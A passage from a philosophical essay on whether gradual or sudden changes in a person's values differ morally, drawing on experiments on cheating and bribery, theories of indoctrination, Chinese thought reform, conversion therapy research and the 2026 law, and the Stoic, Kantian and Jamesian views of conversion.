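One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. A second group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 an answer in the third. The gradual group could take 25 cents, then $1, then $2.50, and cheated at twice the rate of the others. The students who could take $2.50 throughout had as many chances to practice cheating as the gradual group, so practice alone can't explain the difference. But the 73 students made only about 24 per group, a small sample for a general claim about human weakness.

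*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite. In its first experiment, 86 students played the head of a construction company competing for contracts. Some could bribe a public official straight away with a private vacation. Others could first invite him to a banquet and offer the vacation later. The banquet gave the company an advantage in a quarter of the later bidding rounds and the vacation in all of them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*. The total cost was the same by either route. According to Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, the only difference was whether a small bribe came before the big one.

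Students were far more likely to offer the vacation when they could do so at once. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* gives the odds as 4.82 times higher. (If 20 percent of the gradual group had offered the vacation, for example, odds 4.82 times higher would mean that about 55 percent of the abrupt group did, which is less than three times the share.) The same pattern appeared in all four experiments, and neither the payoffs nor the students' opinions of bribery accounted for it.

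This conflicts directly with Welsh's result, since both teams looked at what people would do themselves. It conflicts only indirectly with Gino and Bazerman, because people could be quick to seize a corrupt opportunity themselves and still slow to notice someone else's standards slipping. One possible explanation of the bribery results is that the gradual route requires two decisions to do wrong, while the abrupt route requires only one. The steps are also easy to see. A man who invites an official to a banquet knows that he has started bribing him, so the change is gradual but not "insensible" in Hume's sense. That would explain why small steps didn't lull people in the bribery game, but it doesn't explain Welsh's result, because the students in that study could also see how much they were taking.

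Even the simpler claim that small wrongs tend to grow depends on the circumstances. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 76 students play 20 rounds of a computer dice task and report their first throw in each, with higher numbers earning more money. Lying increased over the rounds when students were paid for one randomly chosen round, but rose and then fell when they were paid for all of them. This weakens the claim that minor wrongdoing generally leads to serious wrongdoing, though the study did not compare gradual with sudden temptation.

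Observers still seem to believe in a slippery slope. In *On the Highway to Hell*, Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023) found in four studies that people expect someone who has done one immoral thing to behave worse in the future than he did in the past, partly because they think he will feel less guilt. So small steps in the wrong direction escape criticism when people miss them, but people may be quite suspicious of the steps they do notice.

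These experiments also studied something very different from a change of values. Each took place within a short session, and a student who pockets an extra $2.50 may care about honesty as much as he did when he arrived.

### Calling someone a different person

Research on how people judge identity is more relevant because it concerns changes in character. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* discusses the work of Kevin Tobia, who used the story of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railroad foreman who survived an iron rod through his head and reportedly became much less pleasant. Tobia compared a change for the worse with a change for the better that he meant to be equally large. People were more inclined to say that Gage was still the same person when he had improved.

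An iron rod changes a person quickly whether it makes him better or worse, so speed can't explain why people judge the two changes differently. This difference suggests that many people would accept the racist as the same man the morning after a pill removes his racism, but would doubt that the kind woman is still herself after somebody implants cruelty in her overnight.

The comparison may be flawed. Vilius Dranseika, commenting on the symposium, suspected that people expect others to improve morally, so a decline strikes them as a bigger change than an equal improvement. He had run a small pilot study that asked people to rate how much Gage had changed on a scale from one to seven, but the ratings were so high in both versions that the study could not have shown a difference. Tobia also suspected that expectation plays a part, and he compared two slow changes. When a two-year-old who speaks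 in one- or two-word sentences grows into a very articulate adult, nobody doubts that she is the same person. Tobia predicted that people would be less sure if an articulate adult declined, over many years, into speaking like a two-year-old.

Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels found something similar when they asked people about their own futures in *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (2017). Over five studies, people thought that getting better would disrupt their sense of being the same person less than getting worse would, but getting worse was less disruptive for those who expected it. This fits well with Hume's remark about the river. It also suggests why people seem to link speed and identity so closely, because the changes they expect in themselves are mostly slow.

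In the studies by Strohminger and Nichols that Crutchfield relied on, moral traits mattered most both after a pill and in an old friend who had changed over time. Strohminger and Nichols also found that emotional and autobiographical memories were fairly important, as Tobia notes in the symposium. But the pill and the old friend appeared in separate studies with different stories, so comparing them cannot show whether the speed of the change made any difference.

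None of the studies described here varied only the speed of a change in values. This is a serious gap because philosophers regularly appeal to people's aversion to overnight change as if its cause were known. In a simple experiment, participants could read about a racist man who loses his racism through a drug, either overnight or through tiny doses over ten years. In half the stories he would choose the drug, and in the other half a doctor would give it to him secretly. Participants would then say whether he was still the same person and whether anyone had wronged him.

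To test Hume's explanation, the researchers would need one more variation, in which some readers follow the man through a series of short scenes and others see only how he was at the beginning and at the end. If only the readers who follow the scenes find the slow change more acceptable, their preference probably comes from the smoothness of the story. If the other readers also find it more acceptable, Hume's explanation is at best incomplete.

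### Changes that nobody notices

If people object less to slow changes because they fail to notice them, the lack of objection is poor evidence that the changes are harmless. Going unnoticed may even make them worse. Beth, the philosopher whose dean has her brainwashed overnight, at least wakes up surprised by her new enthusiasm for work. Her surprise, and that of colleagues who saw her the day before, gives her a reason to ask questions. If the dean had spread the treatment over ten years, she might have attributed the change to getting older.

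Martin's wife secretly puts a drop of a drug in his coffee every morning. Daily doses give him more chances to catch her with the bottle. But because each dose is small, he may find it harder to notice that he is changing.

Suppose Martin would have a 50 percent chance of noticing the change if it all happened overnight. If his chance of noticing a step shrinks in proportion to the step, dividing the change into ten gives him a 5 percent chance each time, or about 40 percent overall, which is not much lower than before. But if the chance shrinks with the square of the step, he has only a 0.5 percent chance each time, or about 5 percent overall. If the change is then spread over 3,650 mornings, his chance of ever noticing falls to about one in 7,300. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for changes of value, but Simons's work on vision makes the second plausible. Both calculations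 also assume that Martin compares himself only with the day before. An old diary or a friend back from Australia could show him the whole ten years' change at once.

The man with Parkinson's disease became manic so gradually that there was no obvious day when he or his family could say he had changed. While his stimulator was on, he denied that his personality had altered. He recognized the change only when doctors switched the device off, which abruptly gave him a sharp contrast with his manic state.

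Another patient, whom Jennifer Rowe discusses in The Brains Blog symposium, shows how much difference awareness of a change can make. A man in his forties developed a sexual interest in children, which went away when surgeons removed a brain tumor and came back when the tumor regrew. He couldn't control his behavior, but he knew it was wrong and told people he was afraid of what he might do. Rowe is inclined to regard him as the same man with a terrible new tendency, since he still accepted the moral norms he had always shared with everyone else. He could disown the change and ask for help, which the man with Parkinson's couldn't do while he denied that he had changed.

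Suppose the stimulator had made the man with Parkinson's manic within an hour of his doctor turning it on. He might have denied it just as firmly, but his doctor and family would have seen the difference and could have objected for him that afternoon, before he took out any mortgages. In that respect the gradual change was worse, even though its individual steps were milder. Some unnoticed changes are harmless, such as ceasing to like a pop song. An unnoticed change is dangerous when the person would have had good reason to contest it, and more sinister when somebody has slowed it down to hide it.

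A person who contests a change may still accept it. In the Parkinson's case, which Albert Leentjens and other Dutch doctors reported in 2004, the man was bedridden without stimulation and manic with it, and medication didn't control the mania. The doctors asked him to decide while the device was off, when he could see his situation clearly and they judged him competent. He chose to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. He ended up with the same altered personality he had earlier denied having, but this time he had compared it with the alternative.

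## Slow education and therapy that are still troubling

Nobody meant to make the man with Parkinson's disease manic, but people also change one another's values slowly and on purpose, sometimes with dreadful results. A school can train a child to enjoy cruelty. Prison guards can pressure a man for years until he confesses to crimes he never committed, and a therapist can spend much of a boy's adolescence trying to rid him of his attraction to men. If slowness were enough to make a change of values acceptable, all of these would be acceptable.

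### What counts as indoctrination

People who dislike how a teacher is changing her pupils often accuse her of indoctrination, and philosophers of education have argued since the 1960s about what the accusation means. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, groups their theories by whether they focus on the content taught, the teaching method, or the effect on the pupils. Other theories focus on the teacher's intentions.

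The British philosopher Antony Flew thought that indoctrination required a doctrine, roughly an unproven claim that belongs to a religious or political system. A teacher who hits children until they recite that the earth goes round the sun is a hard case for this view. The claim is true and well supported, but the children's only reason to accept it is fear.

Theories about method handle his case better. The Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026) describes the idea that a teacher indoctrinates pupils if she bypasses their rational capacities or leaves them unable to think critically about the subject later. The second condition is a test of outcome. The American philosopher Harvey Siegel also cares about how pupils end up holding their beliefs. If no evidence could affect what they think, something has gone wrong even if they happen to be right.

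Ivan Snook defined indoctrination by the teacher's intention: she indoctrinates her pupils if she means them to believe something regardless of the evidence. John White held a similar view. Lang (2009) quotes White's rule that a child should believe a claim only if "he has come to see that there are good grounds for believing it."

The school that teaches cruelty is a difficult case for several of these theories because it may never tell the girl anything that could be true or false. It praises her for tormenting weaker pupils and shames her for showing pity. Lang reports that Snook limited indoctrination to the teaching of propositions. On that view, a school that trained only her feelings would not be indoctrinating her. It would have to teach her a claim as well, such as that weak children deserve what they get. That seems too lenient on the school. The natural fix is to apply the theories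 to values as well as beliefs. It then helps to imagine a second school that uses the same praise and shame to make a cruel girl kind.

| Where the fault lies | School that teaches cruelty | School that teaches kindness by the same methods |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Guilty | Innocent |
| Method | Guilty, because it uses praise and shame in place of reasons | Guilty |
| Intention | Guilty if the teachers want her to stay cruel whatever she learns | Guilty if they want her to stay kind whatever she learns |
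| Outcome | Guilty if she can no longer question her cruelty | Guilty if she can no longer question her kindness |

None of these tests depends on how long the change takes, so a hypnotist who produced the same cruelty in an afternoon would fail them in the same way. The length of the schooling matters indirectly, and in this respect slowness makes the school worse. A girl who has spent ten years laughing at other children's tears will probably find it harder to question the habit than one who has spent a week at it.

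The school's methods are objectionable mainly because it punishes and shames the girl for every act of pity, and she cannot leave because the law makes her attend. The school also suppresses opposing arguments if no teacher will ever explain why someone might be kind. But it may be open about its aims, and unless her parents agree with the teachers, she may not be isolated from other views.

However, most good parents use some of the same methods. A mother whose two-year-old bites his sister tells him off, and praises him when he is gentle, without first explaining why biting is wrong. The philosopher R. S. Peters saw a paradox here, because children seem to need habits they didn't acquire by reasoning before they can reason about morality at all. If the method alone made the cruel school wrong, the mother would be wrong too. She can reply that her son will later hear the reasons and be free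 to dispute them. She might also say it is true that he shouldn't bite people.

### Hand's test of justification

The British philosopher Michael Hand develops the mother's second defense in *Moral education and indoctrination*. He starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what morality requires and why. If the reasons for moral standards are open to reasonable dispute, it seems that a teacher can get children to believe the standards are justified only by indoctrinating them. Hand replies that much of morality is disputed, but not all of it.

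In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand divides moral standards into justified, controversial and unjustified ones. Hand thinks teachers should try to persuade pupils to accept the justified standards and to see through the bad arguments for the unjustified ones. With controversial standards, they should help pupils understand both sides and form their own views. Hand defends the justified standards by arguing that people live close together, have limited sympathy for strangers, and compete for scarce goods. They would constantly fall into conflict if they didn't hold one another to rules against killing, stealing and cheating, so everyone has reason to support such rules.

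Cruelty clearly fails Hand's test. The girl's teachers should be showing her why the arguments for tormenting people are bad, and her school does the opposite. But Ferkany notes that Hand, like Snook, uses "indoctrination" only for teaching beliefs by non-rational means, which apparently leaves out attempts to shape desires. So a school that only trains the girl to enjoy cruelty does something terrible by Hand's standards without indoctrinating her. The kind school could train her feelings with Hand's approval, and the main difference between the two schools is that only the kind school's standards are justified.

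Clayton and Stevens doubt that Hand can combine his defense of morality with a ban on indoctrination. They think reasonable disagreement is a distraction and that the two parts of his theory are in tension. This tension could arise because, if the point of moral rules is to keep people from fighting, a method that made children follow the rules without thinking might work better than an argument, which some of them will always reject. Hand needs a separate reason to respect the children's judgment, and that reason would apply even when the standards being taught are justified. A teacher who terrified her class into honesty would still be treating them badly, even though Hand thinks she should teach honesty.

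So neither the content of the lesson nor the way of teaching it seems to be enough by itself to determine whether the teaching is wrong. The cruel school is wrong in both what it teaches and how it teaches, so its slowness does little to excuse it.

### Pereboom's Professor Plum

The girl could not have prevented her schooling. Is she to blame when she torments a junior colleague at thirty? The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses a similar upbringing to argue that nobody deserves blame for anything if earlier causes determine everything people do. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even then, provided their minds work in the right way.

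In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explains how Pereboom builds the argument. Professor Plum decides to kill someone for his own advantage. He satisfies the conditions that various compatibilists have proposed. For example, he endorses the desire he acts on, and he would have held back if he had seen a strong enough reason to. Pereboom tells the story four times, changing only the source of Plum's selfish reasoning.

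| What makes Plum reason selfishly | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists press a button just before he begins to deliberate | A moment |
| Neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life | One intervention, with effects that last for decades |
| His family and community train him strictly while he is too young to resist | Years |
| Ordinary causes determine his character, and nobody manipulates him | A lifetime |

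Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no change from one row to the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the last row either. In that row, Plum is like everyone else in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

Critics reject the argument at different points. Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* objects to the row with the button because it is unclear what the neuroscientists' technology does to Plum. If it takes over his thinking, he is hardly acting, which would explain why he isn't responsible but would not apply to someone with a strict upbringing. If it merely influences him as ordinary causes do, a compatibilist can reply that he is responsible. John Martin Fischer also objects early in the sequence, because a person whose reasoning comes from someone else's machine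 hasn't made it his own. Pereboom replies that Plum could own his reasoning as fully in the first row as in the second.

Alfred Mele, who invented Beth and her interfering dean, doubts that determinism explains the reaction to the early rows. If the neuroscientists' equipment had a small chance of failing, nothing would strictly determine the murder, but Plum would seem just as blameless when the equipment worked. Other critics object to the last row because it is the only one in which no other person shapes Plum. Pereboom answers that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine formed by chance had done the neuroscientists' work.

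Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He starts with the ordinary Plum of the last row and says it is far from obvious that this man is blameless. If nothing important changes between the rows, perhaps the man with the strict upbringing and even the man with the button are responsible too. It is hard to accept that the man with the button is responsible, but no harder than accepting that no murderer has ever deserved blame.

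Pereboom replaces a moment's interference with years of training and expects the reader's verdict to stay the same, though he wasn't writing about speed. Many critics who reject his conclusion share that expectation. Fischer would count the trained Plum as more responsible, though not simply because the training took years. Most of us would also condemn the girl's school, because her teachers wronged her when she was eight, whether or not she deserves blame at thirty for what they taught her to enjoy.

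### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

After the Communists took power in China in 1949, they tried to remake the outlook of prisoners, students and officials through a program called thought reform. The program was slow, laborious and not very effective, although the word an American journalist popularized for it, "brainwashing", suggests something quick and irresistible.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, and described them in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). One Westerner, a French physician he calls Dr. Vincent, spent three and a half years in prison. His captors put him in a small cell with prisoners who had already made progress in their own reform. For eight days and nights he hardly slept, while interrogators demanded a confession and, between sessions, his cellmates shouted at him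 to admit he was a spy. He wore chains and needed help to eat. Eventually he made up a confession. His captors became much gentler later, once he had learned to give them the kind of account they wanted.

In the long phase that followed, the prisoners met for many hours a day to study Communist texts, criticize one another and confess to harmful thoughts. Lifton describes how the captors first attacked a man's sense of who he was, then made him feel guilty, got him to betray friends, and offered him relief if he kept confessing. By the end, he had retold his whole life as a series of crimes against the Chinese people. Chinese students went through a milder version at special colleges, where a course typically took about six months. Their groups were friendly at first, and the pressure to confess came later, when it was hard to hold back without letting down new friends.

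The psychologist Edgar Schein studied a related program by interviewing American prisoners of the Korean War as they came home in 1953. Their Chinese captors had separated officers from the other men, which removed the people who might have organized resistance, and often held back letters unless they contained bad news. Prisoners had to attend hours-long lectures and then discuss them until everyone gave acceptable answers. The captors rewarded cooperation with food or small privileges and recruited informers, so the men stopped trusting one another. The compulsory lectures continued for about a year, though many of the men were prisoners for more than two.

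Very few prisoners changed sides. About 3,700 Americans went home in the two prisoner exchanges, and 21 refused to go, or roughly one in 180. One British marine also refused, as did more than 300 South Koreans. Even these men hadn't all become communists. Some of the Americans had informed on fellow prisoners and feared punishment at home, and Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, hoped to escape segregation. Most of the 21 left China within about a dozen years. (On the other side, more than 14,000 Chinese prisoners refused to return to China. Many had good reason to fear the Communists, but anti-communist prisoners had also beaten and threatened men who wanted to go home. Refusing repatriation is therefore a poor measure of what someone believes.)

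The changes Lifton saw mostly didn't last either. Several of his Westerners arrived in Hong Kong confused, and a few defended the people who had imprisoned them. When he contacted them again three or four years later, most had returned to something like their old political views, though many still struggled with guilt and fear. But a Chinese student whom the program had thoroughly convinced would have had little reason to leave for Hong Kong and talk to an American psychiatrist, so Lifton's interviews probably underestimate how well it worked on people who stayed.

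Dr. Vincent's case shows what makes thought reform horrifying. He couldn't leave, and he had no contact with anyone who would tell him he was innocent. His captors punished wrong answers with chains and exhaustion, and they used shame to make him police his own thoughts. But the officials said openly that they meant to reform him. The six-month courses for students used less physical force and relied more on isolation and shame.

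A slow method did give prisoners a valuable chance to pretend. Many of the Americans held in Korea learned to say what the lecturers wanted and went on thinking what they liked. They could not have done this with an implant that worked overnight, but they could do it with the slow method only because it worked badly.

### What happens in conversion therapy

The young man in case 6 asks a therapist to rid him of his attraction to men. Attraction isn't a value, but his hatred of it and the life he hopes to lead without it are closely connected to his values. Even if therapy fails to change his attraction, it could still change his sense of his own worth.

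Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson describes the history of conversion therapy in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Therapists once gave patients electric shocks or drugs that made them vomit, or told them to snap an elastic band on the wrist whenever they had an unwanted thought. Most now only talk. Mathew Shurka, who received conversion therapy as a boy, said his therapist told him that being gay was a mental illness and that he could never be happy unless he was cured. His therapists came to blame his mother and told him to avoid speaking to her, and he had barely any contact with her for three years. He became more depressed and thought about suicide.

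Kaley Chiles, the Colorado counselor who brought the case, describes her work very differently. She says she starts without goals of her own and asks her clients for theirs. Some are happy with their sexuality and want help with family trouble, while others hope to reduce attractions they don't want. She says she uses no drugs or coercion. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute, Shurka's from a brief he filed with the Court and Chiles's from her legal complaint, so neither shows what a typical session is like.

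The objection in Shurka's story rests on isolation, shame and the suppression of something he badly needed to hear, that gay people can live good lives. A boy whose parents send him to therapy may also be unable to leave. If Chiles describes her practice accurately, it lacks most of these features, and clients who dislike the sessions can presumably stop.

Case 6 also lacks most of them. The young man is a volunteer, he works at the change himself, and he has years in which to quit. He seems to have nearly everything that made the angry woman's cognitive behavioral therapy acceptable. People are still uneasy, partly because his wish to change comes from shame he was taught by the people who raised him. Hand lists the ban on homosexual acts among the unjustified moral standards, which teachers should help children to reject. On that view, the young man's elders spent his childhood teaching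 him the opposite of what they should have, and the therapist is now helping him to obey them.

He also needs to know whether the treatment works. If it doesn't, he will pay for years of failed treatment, even if his therapist shares none of his elders' views.

### The evidence on whether it works and what it does

In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies published from 1960 to 2007. It concluded that the recent studies were too weak to show whether conversion therapy was effective or safe, and that the better early experiments gave little reason to expect sexual orientation to change lastingly. Jackson quotes its finding of "no empirical evidence" that therapy in childhood can alter adult same-sex orientation. She also cites the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, a federal agency, which found no peer-reviewed research showing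 that conversion therapy works for transgender and other gender-nonconforming young people.

Supporters of conversion therapy most often cited a 2003 study by Robert Spitzer, a prominent psychiatrist. He had interviewed 200 people by telephone who said that therapy or religious effort had made them more heterosexual. He chose them because they reported a change, so the study couldn't show how often people change, and he had no way to check what they told him. In 2012, Spitzer apologized for claiming that the therapy worked.

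Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse did better by following people over time. They started with 98 members of Christian ministries that promised change. After six or seven years, they had enough information to classify 61 of them, and counted 14 as having successfully become heterosexual. That is 23 percent of the 61 but only 14 percent of the 98, and people the program disappointed may have been more likely to drop out. The study also had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. The average participant did not become more distressed, which counts against the claim that everyone who tries to change gets worse.

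Other research gives more reason to worry about harm. In a study published in 2018, Caitlin Ryan and colleagues surveyed 245 young LGBT adults in California. Of those who reported no attempts to change them, 22 percent had attempted suicide. The figure was 48 percent if their parents had tried to change them, and 63 percent if their parents had also involved therapists or religious leaders. The sample wasn't random, though, and parents who send a child to be cured may also reject the child in many other ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having such parents.

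In a 2020 study of a national probability sample of 1,518 people, John Blosnich and colleagues found that about 7 percent had been through efforts to change their sexual orientation. After adjustment for background and childhood adversity, these people had nearly twice the odds of ever having thought about suicide. But respondents were reporting on their whole lives, so some may have sought therapy because they were already suicidal. Paul Sullins reanalyzed the data in 2022, tried to establish which came first, and found no increase in suicidal behavior after the therapy. Critics objected to how he determined the order. The order is hard to establish from a survey because therapy can last for years and suicidal thoughts come and go.

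No one has run a modern randomized trial, and it would be hard to justify one. The evidence that therapy changes sexual orientation is therefore very weak. The evidence that it harms people is fairly consistent but doesn't establish how much of the harm the therapy itself causes. Jackson also notes that some participants in the studies reported benefits at first and harm later. This matters for slow treatments, because a young man who checked his progress after six months might conclude that he should carry on.

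### The law in 2026

In 2019, Colorado banned licensed professionals from practicing conversion therapy on minors. It is one of more than 20 states with restrictions, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rules against Colorado's conversion therapy ban on First Amendment grounds*, and a counselor who breaks its law can be fined up to $5,000 and lose her license. Chiles challenged the ban only as it applied to talk therapy.

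On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado's law discriminated by viewpoint because it let a counselor support a minor's gay identity but not help the minor change it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test, under which a state must show that it has narrowly tailored its restriction to a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices strongly hinted the ban would fail. The Court did not find that the therapy works or is safe, and Chiles had not challenged the ban on physical treatments.

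Lower courts have begun to follow the ruling. In July, a federal appeals court revived a challenge by two counselors in Missouri (Gryboski, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling in favor of 'conversion therapy' ban*). The Catholic Herald's *Michigan court blocks enforcement of state's 'conversion therapy' ban* reports that Michigan can no longer enforce its restrictions against talk therapy. In August, Gryboski (2026) reported that a challenge in Washington State had also been revived (*Christian Therapist's Challenge to Wash. State's 'conversion therapy' Ban Revived*). Bard (2026) argues in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a critical analysis for an Oxford human rights blog, that LGBTQ young people will bear most of the consequences.

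The justices' disagreement resembles the argument about indoctrination. Colorado's law judged therapy by which way it tried to change the client. Gorsuch pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, so legislators then could have used the same reasoning to ban counselors from affirming gay clients' sexuality. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result, thought a law that regulated what counselors say without taking sides would raise a harder question. Jackson replied that a state regulating medical treatment may forbid one that fails and does harm, even if the therapist delivers it in words.

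Britain is trying a different approach with a draft law for England and Wales, which the government published on June 25, 2026 (Full Fact, 2026). The UK government's *Explanatory Notes* (2026) define a conversion practice as one intended to give someone a particular sexual orientation or transgender identity, take one away, or change his beliefs about it. To be a crime under the UK government's *Conversion Practices Bill*, the practice must also be abusive and cause either serious harm to the person's health or serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts his daily life. UA.News' *UK Conservatives withdraw support for conversion practices ban* reports that the maximum penalty is five years in prison and that the Conservative Party now opposes the bill, mainly because of what it covers on gender identity.

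Neither law treats a gradual approach as a defense. A therapist who shamed a boy over ten years could commit the British offense, just as one who did it in a weekend could.

### What the defender of speed can reply

A philosopher who thinks speed matters can accept all of this, because she doesn't have to claim that speed is the only thing that can make a change wrong. A drunk driver is dangerous at 20 miles an hour, but that doesn't make it safe for a sober one to drive at 100. Likewise, the fact that shame, isolation and force can make a slow change wrong doesn't show that a fast change without them is acceptable.

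This reply is logically correct. Slow wrongs refute the view that a gradual change must be acceptable, but not the view that abruptness is one objection among several. In the driving comparison, though, we know that high speed is dangerous because sober drivers crash harder at 100 than at 20. To make a similar case about values, the defender still has to show that one of these slow wrongs would be worse if it happened faster and nothing else changed.

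It is not clear that Dr. Vincent's reform would have been worse if it had taken one night instead of three and a half years. The faster version would have spared him a great deal of suffering. It would also have removed his chance to resist or pretend, but that chance exists only because the slow method can fail, so it is no advantage to someone on whom the method was certain to work. Conversion therapy doesn't work, so there is no effective slow version to compare with a fast one. In 2014, Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu discussed the danger that drugs might one day succeed where talking has failed, and that intolerant communities would use them on gay people. It is hard to believe they would stop worrying if such a drug had to be taken for ten years rather than once.

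Some of these wrongs depend on being slow. The Chinese students had to become friends with the others in their groups before the fear of losing those friends could be used against them, and a child takes years to learn to feel ashamed of pity. Someone who thinks speed matters could say that suddenness still counts a little against the overnight versions, and that these other features usually outweigh it. No example of a slow wrong can rule that out. But brainwashing and secret implants usually share several of the same features, so the more he relies on those features to explain why the slow cases are so bad, the less he needs suddenness to explain why the fast ones are.

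Suppose the kind girl will be cruel at eighteen whatever her parents do, and they can choose only between ten years at the school and an implant the night before her birthday. If there were any hope of getting her out, they would be right to choose the school. Without that hope, choosing the school would mean ten years in which she is humiliated and mistreats weaker pupils.

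## Sudden changes that are welcomed

Some of the most admired changes in people's values were sudden. According to the Book of Acts, Paul was traveling to Damascus to arrest Christians when a light and a voice stopped him, and within days he was preaching their faith. Christians don't usually think he should have changed more slowly. Someone who thinks suddenness always counts against a change can say that Paul's new faith was good enough to outweigh its suddenness. But some philosophers have argued that becoming good has to be at least partly sudden.

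### The Stoics and Plutarch

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, thought that everyone is either completely virtuous or completely vicious, so a person can pass from vice to virtue only in an instant. The training beforehand may take decades, and *Stoic Apatheia Reconsidered* (Shogry 2026) argues that, on the Stoic view, even grief and shame at one's own vice do not hinder it. But the student is no happier until he becomes virtuous. The Stoics compared this to drowning, where it makes no difference whether someone is yards or inches from the surface (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). After the change, he outwardly does what he did before, but now with full understanding, which for the Stoics makes it right action in the strict sense.

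The Greek essayist Plutarch attacked this doctrine in *Progress in Virtue*, written around AD 100. He argued that a music student can tell he is improving because his ignorance shrinks. If moral training never reduces a man's vice, he can't tell that he is improving, and he must eventually lose in one second all the vice that years of training didn't reduce.

The Stoics also said that the new sage might not notice what had happened to him. Plutarch found this incredible, since a man who was the worst of men in the morning and the best by evening could hardly miss the change. Finally, he accused the Stoics of not believing what they taught. They treated the faults of Aristides, an Athenian famous for his justice, as equal to those of the cruel tyrant Phalaris, but in practice they admired Aristides and would have avoided Phalaris.

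The Stoics have a fair explanation of how someone could become a sage without noticing. The final step might change very little in the person, even if the Stoics attach enormous importance to it. Similarly, a locksmith filing a key may not know that a tiny stroke was the last one needed until he tries the key in the door.

Plutarch is more convincing than the Stoics about degrees of virtue. A man who has stopped beating his servants but still shouts at them is better than he was. Plutarch compared moral progress to a voyage, in which sailors use the wind and the hours that have passed to estimate how far they have come. If he is right, there may be no moment at which a person becomes good. If the Stoics are right, there is such a moment, but it can come at the end of a very slow process, just as a child grows up over eighteen years and becomes a legal adult on a single day.

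### Kant's revolution and reform

In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant argued that becoming good requires both a revolution and a gradual reform. He thought that people act on maxims, or personal principles, and that one fundamental maxim underlies the rest. This maxim determines whether a person puts duty or self-love first when the two conflict. A bad person puts self-love first, and becoming good means reversing that order.

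Kant demanded a revolution because someone can fix his vices one at a time and still rank self-love above duty. A drinker may become temperate for his health, and a liar may become honest for his reputation. With enough practice their conduct may be faultless, but both still put themselves first. This ranking can't be partly reversed, because duty has no exceptions. A man who does his duty only until the sacrifice is too great still ranks self-love higher. So he needs "a single unchangeable decision" to reverse the ranking. Kant admitted that he could not explain how a corrupt person manages this, but he thought that we have a duty to do it and that no one can have a duty to do the impossible.

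Kant also demanded gradual reform because a person's desires and habits resist the decision, and the person has to work against them for the rest of his life. He and others can judge how strong his new principle is only by how well he masters his inclinations over time, and he can never be certain that the revolution took place. Kant thought that God, who sees the principle directly and takes in the whole endless struggle at once, could regard the change as a revolution, though to human beings it looks like slow improvement.

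On Kant's view, the example of the racist man who loses his contempt during a public debate looks a little too tidy. Kant would expect him to go home resolved to change, then catch himself the next morning choosing a bus seat by the skin color of the person next to it. Even after a real change of heart in one evening, he would probably have years of work left to do.

But Kant gives no reason to prefer a quick change. He thought that people choose their fundamental maxim outside time, so the choice has no duration or speed. It has to be undivided, but that doesn't make it quick. He also insisted that a person has to make himself good and may not wait for God to do it for him. On that view a pill could not bring about the revolution, whether it worked in a night or a decade, though nothing in his argument seems to rule out a drug that weakened the man's flinch on the bus.

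### James on conversion

The psychologist and philosopher William James (1902) collected first-hand accounts of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*. *Lecture IX* defines conversion as a process, "gradual or sudden", by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy through a firmer hold on religious realities. James adopted his former student Edwin Starbuck's distinction between volitional conversion, in which a person builds up new habits piece by piece, and self-surrender, in which the person stops struggling and the change seems to come by itself, often all at once. Revival preachers recognized only conversion through crisis, but James objects, in a passage that The Victorian Web reprints, that some people plainly grow in holiness "without a cataclysm".

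William James suspected that many sudden conversions had developed over a long time. *The Varieties of Religious Experience* describes "subconsciously maturing processes" whose results a person suddenly becomes aware of. James's best illustration, taken from Tolstoy, is a loss of faith. A man of 26, out hunting with his brother, knelt to pray before going to sleep, as he had done since childhood. His brother asked whether he still kept that up, and the man never prayed again. Tolstoy compares the remark to a finger pushing a wall that was already about to fall, because the man had lost his faith long before without noticing.

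The theory needs independent evidence, since anyone can claim after a sudden conversion that the change had been developing subconsciously. James found it in the work of the psychologist George Coe, who examined 77 people who had converted or had tried to. *The Varieties of Religious Experience* reports that Coe looked at how easily they could be hypnotized and how prone they were to such things as hallucinations on the edge of sleep. James thought the results linked sudden conversion to an active subconscious. But they also suggest that sudden converts may be unusually suggestible, in which case a skilled preacher may cause much of the change and could do so just as well for a bad cause.

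James concluded that the form of a conversion tells us about someone's psychology and nothing about its spiritual worth. He expected to find sudden converts, gradual converts and people who had never needed converting at every level of goodness. He would judge a conversion by its fruits, meaning the life that follows, whatever produced it. One might at least expect sudden conversions to wear off quickly, but James cites a survey in which Starbuck followed up a hundred converts and found that most had lost some of their early fervor and only six had given up the faith. (They were describing themselves, and those who had drifted away were presumably harder to find.)

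### Which part of the change is fast

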